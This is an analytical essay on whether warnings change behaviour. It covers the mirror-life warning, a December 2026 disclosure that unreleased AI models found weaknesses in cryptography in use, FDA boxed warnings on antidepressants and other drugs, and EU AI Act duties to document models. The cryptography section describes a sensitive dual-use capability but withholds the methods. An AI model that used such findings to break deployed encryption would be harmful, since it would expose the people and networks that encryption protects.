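Most of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same ones, such as left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and so might the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It could then spread through people, animals and perhaps plants with little to stop it. They thought someone could build one within 10 to 30 years.

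Some of the 38 scientists who wrote the warning had spent years working towards mirror life. The group asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for it, and published a 300-page technical report with its reasons. In 2025 two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with this goal had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

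The published warning probably didn't cause its own authors to stop, because they seem to have changed their minds in conversation, as in the GPT-2 case. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how synthetic biologists lost their enthusiasm as they discussed the idea with people in other fields. Deepa Agashe, who studies bacterial evolution, asked them to consider simple bacteria that live on light and so would not need a supply of mirror-image food. The paper may have discouraged other scientists from starting, but there would be no record of projects that were never started.

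The request was also easy to grant because few laboratories were trying to create mirror life and none was close to succeeding. James Smith, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate it would cost $500 million to $1 billion.

An earlier warning had much less effect. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), scientists first cautioned against mirror organisms in 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The Congressional Research Service (2025) identifies the recipients as the University of California, San Diego, and Yale. The officials who approved the grants may never have heard of the 1992 warning. By contrast, scientists from both universities helped write the 2024 warning, and other supporters set up the Mirror Biology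 Dialogues Fund to keep the subject in front of governments and funders.

Official bodies have since taken up the warning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international safeguards well before anyone can create a mirror organism, and the American government's ban of July 2026 on funding dangerous pathogen research includes such organisms. Some of the responses are not independent of the original authors. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs. Matthew Nicotra, another co-author, helped write *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which recommends starting on legislation and treaties early because they take so long. The advice may still be right, but counting each report as a separate endorsement would overstate how widely the warning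 has persuaded people.

Few scientists openly defend creating mirror bacteria. There is more disagreement about how far restrictions should extend. At a panel in 2026, Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Swiss foundation that studies emerging science, said that public accounts went beyond the science. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), he preferred a few clear, narrow limits to broad global rules.

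Chemists make mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body. The 2024 warning about mirror life supports continuing that work. But in late 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other research could inadvertently open the way to mirror life, especially efforts to build ordinary cells from scratch. Asking scientists in these active fields to hold back would be a much harder test of the warning than asking them not to build something that is at least a decade away.

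### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

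The government had already acted on the private notice. On 2 December the National Security Agency advised people who run the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing both the AI companies' discoveries and the threat from quantum computers. The same day, Anthropic, OpenAI and six other technology companies backed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but set no deadline.

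The case follows the first step of coordinated disclosure, but no single vendor can supply the fix because a weakness in the mathematics affects every system that uses the algorithm. Each operator has to replace the algorithm. The government therefore relayed the warning to thousands of organisations that the two companies could not brief individually.

The clearest change is in the companies' own plans. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the switch of their systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Because they both sent and received this warning and know exactly what they found, their response is weak evidence of what an ordinary operator will do. The government or the companies had also briefed Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that he urged people not to underestimate the problem and to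 assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption.

Much of the later switching would have happened anyway. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had set itself a target of 2029. New purchases for national security systems already had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green had described the change as a historic transition that was under way (quoted in Willison, 2026). To estimate the warning's effect, researchers would have to look for a break in an existing upward trend in adoption, which should be feasible because many internet servers reveal which algorithms they support.

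Organisations outside the briefings have to judge the urgency without seeing the evidence. The NSA told its audience to hurry, but US agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most others. Anthropic had also just published research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The research described no practical way to break them, and the joint statement called the two sets of findings unrelated. Still, an operator who followed the news would have heard doubts about both the old algorithms and their replacements.

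Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the AES cipher. Anthropic said neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the methods gave attackers little to exploit. The December findings concern cryptography still in use, and the companies have not set a date for releasing the details. Operators who are slow to replace it therefore face no deadline like Project Zero's, but publishing the details before they switch would put their users at risk.

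The request is at least easy to check, because one can see whether a system uses the new algorithms. An open letter from August 2026 was much less specific. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and called for "collective action" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). If a hospital improved its security that autumn, it would be hard to tell whether the letter was the reason.

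### Why successes are easier to find

Most of these cases are well known because something happened afterwards. Suppose that in a hypothetical year people send 1,000 direct warnings and 50 lead to a change. If journalists report half of the successes and 1% of the failures, the public hears of 25 successes and about ten failures. Direct warnings would then seem to work about 70% of the time, although the true rate is 5%.

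Some failures also become famous, but mainly when a disaster follows, as at Equifax. If a manager ignores an engineer's warning about a model and the model causes no visible harm, the engineer has nothing newsworthy to report. Companies may also make people sign confidentiality agreements before discussing a problem, which hides both refusals to act and successful warnings.

Software security has the best evidence because Project Zero records each warning when it sends it, before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers who warn AI developers about a dangerous model or dataset could do the same. They would need to record the recipient, the request and the date, then publish the whole list, including unanswered warnings, after an agreed delay.

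## Warnings the law requires: drug labels and AI documentation

The scientists who warned about mirror life did so voluntarily, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a company that sells a prescription drug in the United States to put a warning on the label. Pharmacies and insurers keep records of prescriptions, so researchers can compare what doctors prescribed before and after a warning. European law now requires many AI developers to document their models for the companies that build on them, but nobody keeps a similar record of what those companies do.

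### How a boxed warning reaches a doctor

A boxed warning is the FDA's strongest. It appears in a black border at the top of the information for prescribers, and the FDA uses it for risks that are especially severe or affect many people. Doctors can learn of it in several ways:

- **Label and advertisements.** The manufacturer prints the warning, and the FDA writes to companies whose advertising does not fairly balance risks and benefits, as the National Academies describe.
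- **Letters and alerts.** "Dear Healthcare Provider" letters go to professionals, while advisories and safety alerts also address the public.
- **Pharmacies.** Software may show an alert when someone prescribes or dispenses the drug, and for some drugs the pharmacist gives the patient a printed guide.
- **Risk programmes.** Since 2007 the FDA has required some manufacturers to take further steps, which can include getting patients' consent, according to *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs.

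Liability gives manufacturers and doctors a reason to take warnings seriously. Patients can sue a manufacturer that failed to warn of a known danger, though in most American states the manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. MassTortDefense, a blog on product-liability law, notes that these cases often raise the issue of whether anyone read and heeded the warning. A doctor may prescribe a drug despite its warning, but might have to defend that decision in a malpractice case.

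### Which warnings changed prescribing

Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues published the main review of these warnings in 2012, after presenting the results a year earlier in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011). They screened 1,432 articles and kept 49 studies of 16 drugs or drug classes. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants. Boxed warnings featured in 25 studies, advisories or alerts in 23, and letters in 14; some studies covered more than one type.

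| FDA's advice | Typical response |
|---|---|
| Monitor patients more closely | Small, short-lived increases in monitoring, and less use of the drug |
| Don't combine the drug with certain others | Gradual change, with significant declines in most cases after more than a year or repeated warnings |
| Avoid the drug in a particular group | Less use in that group, and also in other groups |
| Use caution in general | Anything from a large change to none |

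The studies differed too much for an average effect to be meaningful. UChicago Medicine's summary, *Study* (2012), called the effects of the warnings "varied and unpredictable". Use fell especially sharply after warnings about one particular drug, although the amount of switching to similar drugs varied.

Some individual effects were large. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* examined the use of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. After the FDA warned of psychiatric side effects, use fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Use also fell in the health system for military veterans, but that system had added its own safety measures, so the study could not separate their effect from that of the FDA's warning. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016 after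 a large trial gave reassuring results. By then, some smokers who would have benefited from the drug had probably gone without it.

Timing can also make an official warning look more effective than it was. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* found that use of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, peaked in May 2007, the month a medical journal published an analysis linking it to heart attacks. Use had fallen substantially by October, before the Canadian regulator issued its warning in November. Comparing the years before and after that warning would attribute to the warning a decline that began months earlier. The journal article and news coverage of it are a more likely cause of the early decline, which suggests that published research can change professional practice quickly if it gets enough attention.

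### The antidepressant warnings

In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour in people under 18 soon after they started treatment. It announced a boxed warning a year later, and from January 2005 required it on labels and in advertisements for all antidepressants, according to The Hospitalist. In May 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely but did not tell them to stop prescribing.

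In a 2014 *BMJ* paper, Christine Lu and colleagues used records from 11 American health plans to measure the response to the warnings. They compared the second year after the first warnings with an estimate of what would have happened if earlier trends had continued.

| Age | Did the warning cover them yet? | Antidepressants dispensed | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | Yes | −31.0% | +21.7% |
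| 18–29 | No | −24.3% | +33.7% |
| 30–64 | No | −14.5% | +5.2% (not significant) |

The fall among young adults was nearly four-fifths as large as among adolescents, although the FDA had not yet warned about young adults. Doctors and patients may have heard that antidepressants were dangerous but not which age group the warning covered. The warnings also received heavy news coverage, so the figures do not show how much a label alone would have achieved.

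There is much less evidence that doctors monitored patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, as the FDA wanted. In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 relevant studies and judged that 11 had designs good enough to limit bias. Only one of the 11 measured this monitoring, and it found no increase. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the reviewers advised caution about that conclusion because there was so little research. Several studies found that young people also received less mental health care of other kinds.

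### Whether the warnings did harm

Soumerai and colleagues also report marked increases in drug poisonings and suicide deaths after the decline in care, and want the FDA to reconsider the warnings. Lu's 2014 study found no change in suicide deaths. Lu and Soumerai worked on both papers, so the review isn't a fully independent check on the earlier result.

Poisonings are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, since they include accidental overdoses and leave out other methods. The increases also sound larger as percentages than in absolute terms. Lu and colleagues estimated about two extra poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults.

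On the other side, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) defend the boxed warning in *Duty to Warn* because it followed randomised, placebo-controlled trials. *Risk and Protective Factors of Self-harm and Suicidality in Adolescents*, a 2024 review, cites one pooled analysis of such trials in which the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.58 times as high on the drug as on a placebo. Such trials are better evidence of a drug's effects than a comparison of prescribing rates and suicide rates, which can change together for other reasons, but they don't test the effects of the warning.

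Both sides could therefore be right. Suppose 1,000 young people would normally take an antidepressant, and 2% of similar patients on a placebo would have suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If the drug multiplies that risk by 1.58, then 3.16% of the 1,000, or about 32 people, would have them. If a warning leads 300 of the 1,000 to go without the drug, and they do as well as the placebo patients, the total falls to about 28. The warning would do net harm only if more than 3.16% of those 300 had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This is possible because they may see nobody, whereas patients who take a placebo in a trial see staff regularly.

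In a commentary, Goodman and Storch (2020) praised the defence of the warning, partly for acknowledging that most of the available data showed correlations, not causes. Goodman had chaired the FDA advisory committee whose hearings led to the boxed warning. The fall in prescribing is well established, but the effect on suicidal behaviour is still uncertain.

### What made an instruction work

Dusetzina found that specific and repeated messages worked better, and that doctors switched faster when they had an alternative drug. Warnings affected new prescriptions more than existing ones. Stopping a drug means changing a treatment that may be working, while a doctor who advises against starting one only has to choose another.

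The FDA's advice to monitor patients was often quite precise, but doctors did not test patients' blood sugar more often when the agency advised it, according to Respiratory Therapy's *FDA messages not always received*. This is probably partly because monitoring takes more work than avoiding a drug. A doctor can avoid a drug with one decision when prescribing, while monitoring requires appointments or tests for months afterwards. Many doctors and patients also didn't know the specific recommendations, so they could respond only to the general impression that a drug was risky.

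Advice to avoid a drug in a named group of patients was easier to follow than a general caution, which named no group to exclude and left doctors to decide how careful to be. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports large declines in drug use in the groups named in warnings and modest declines elsewhere.

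How a warning is distributed also matters. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares two British warnings about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. In Scotland, prescribing fell sharply after the first warning, in 2004, probably because it led doctors to review patients already taking the drugs. The second, in 2009, had no immediate effect. The regulator distributed it less widely and sent health professionals seven other warnings directly in the same three months. Prescribing fell later, but other publications and policies at the time may have been responsible.

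If builders respond as doctors do, a warning to test a model in their own setting will be harder for them to follow than a warning to avoid a specific use. OpenAI's advice to Whisper users included both kinds of warning.

### What AI developers must tell builders in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give information to downstream builders. These providers are the companies or groups that put models capable of many different tasks on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, builders need this information to understand a model and meet their own legal duties.

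*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires model providers to keep two sets of documentation. One set, which regulators can request, includes the results of the provider's evaluations. The other is for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though providers may protect trade secrets.

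The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of the second set:

- the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system that builders can put it into;
- its licence and any acceptable use policies;
- its release date, methods of distribution, size and architecture;
- the formats of its inputs and outputs, and the software and instructions needed to integrate it; and
- the type and origin of the data used to train and test it, and how the provider selected and prepared the data.

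The list does not include known hazards, failures or test results, so a provider could cover every item without writing a caveat. The provider would still have a broader duty to explain the model's limitations, but it would decide what builders need to know. The FDA, by contrast, can require a particular warning.

The annex would fix one problem with voluntary model cards, which sometimes don't mention that the developer has an acceptable use policy. But the Act exempts many of the models on sites like Hugging Face. Providers do not have to prepare either set of documents if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale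 harm.

The exemption is defensible because anyone can test an open model, and small research groups might stop releasing models if they had to document them for every possible builder. But a builder cannot learn from published weights which failures the developer has already seen, and a small company may have no realistic way to discover those failures before its customers do.

### A duty to disclose known failures

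The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments left the duties in Article 53 unchanged but strengthened some rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers cases where a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose. The original provider must then tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and provide documentation and technical access. This requirement is much closer to a drug warning than anything in Annex XII.

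But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. So a provider could write one disclaimer instead of explaining how its system fails. The disclaimer may deter some builders, and it seems fair not to make a provider assist with a use it has ruled out. But a builder who goes ahead anyway will know less about the dangers than one whose supplier wrote no disclaimer.

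Under a separate rule, companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how this requirement will work for someone who publishes a model and never learns who has downloaded it.

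### Deadlines and early enforcement

The table combines the current text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* with the amending regulation and a summary of the Commission's guidance by EUbusiness.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, for models that reach the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and fine providers |
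| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices |

A provider can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, examine models and order changes. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), providers may need to adapt their documentation as technology changes so that it stays useful to builders.

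Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes that the office had been very cooperative until then but now expects providers to have their documentation ready. The requests may well lead to better documentation, but they are not evidence that providers have complied or that builders have read it.

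Regulators may also be slow to enforce this duty. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected enforcement to begin with priorities such as safety and security. National authorities will supervise many of builders' products, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

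Builders can help with enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel they can use to report a model's provider. A builder can easily report missing documentation, but it's much harder to report a failure that the provider knew about and left out of the documentation, because the builder has to discover it first.

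Researchers could use the exemption for open models to measure the law's effect through difference-in-differences, with exempt models as the untreated group. However, documentation in the two groups might have followed different trends even without the law, because large companies make many of the covered models. Researchers would also need to ask builders for the documents, because Article 53 doesn't require providers to publish them.

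### Drug warnings and AI documentation compared

| | Prescription drugs in the United States | General-purpose AI models in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the warning contains | The manufacturer and the FDA, which can require changes | The provider, subject to a minimum list |
| Who must pass it on | The manufacturer | The provider, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption |
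| Who needs to read it | Doctors, who risk a malpractice claim if they ignore it | Builders, who may need it to meet their own legal duties |
| What happens if nobody passes it on | Action by the FDA, or lawsuits by patients | Orders or fines from the Commission |
| What happens if the recipient ignores it | The prescription is usually still legal, but there is a record of it | The use may be legal, and there is often no public record of it |

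Neither system can make anyone read a warning. The drug system has an advantage because a doctor must approve each prescription, and a pharmacist often checks it. An engineer may choose an AI model once for a product that thousands of people use. If that engineer misses a limitation, perhaps nobody else will look for it.

The engineer's customers may not learn of the limitation either. Article 53 requires a model's provider to inform the company that builds on it, but does not require that company to pass the information on. From December 2027 at the earliest, companies that sell high-risk systems will have to give their customers instructions that cover the system's limitations. A business that buys an ordinary AI product may therefore receive no warning even if the model's provider and the product's maker both comply with Article 53.
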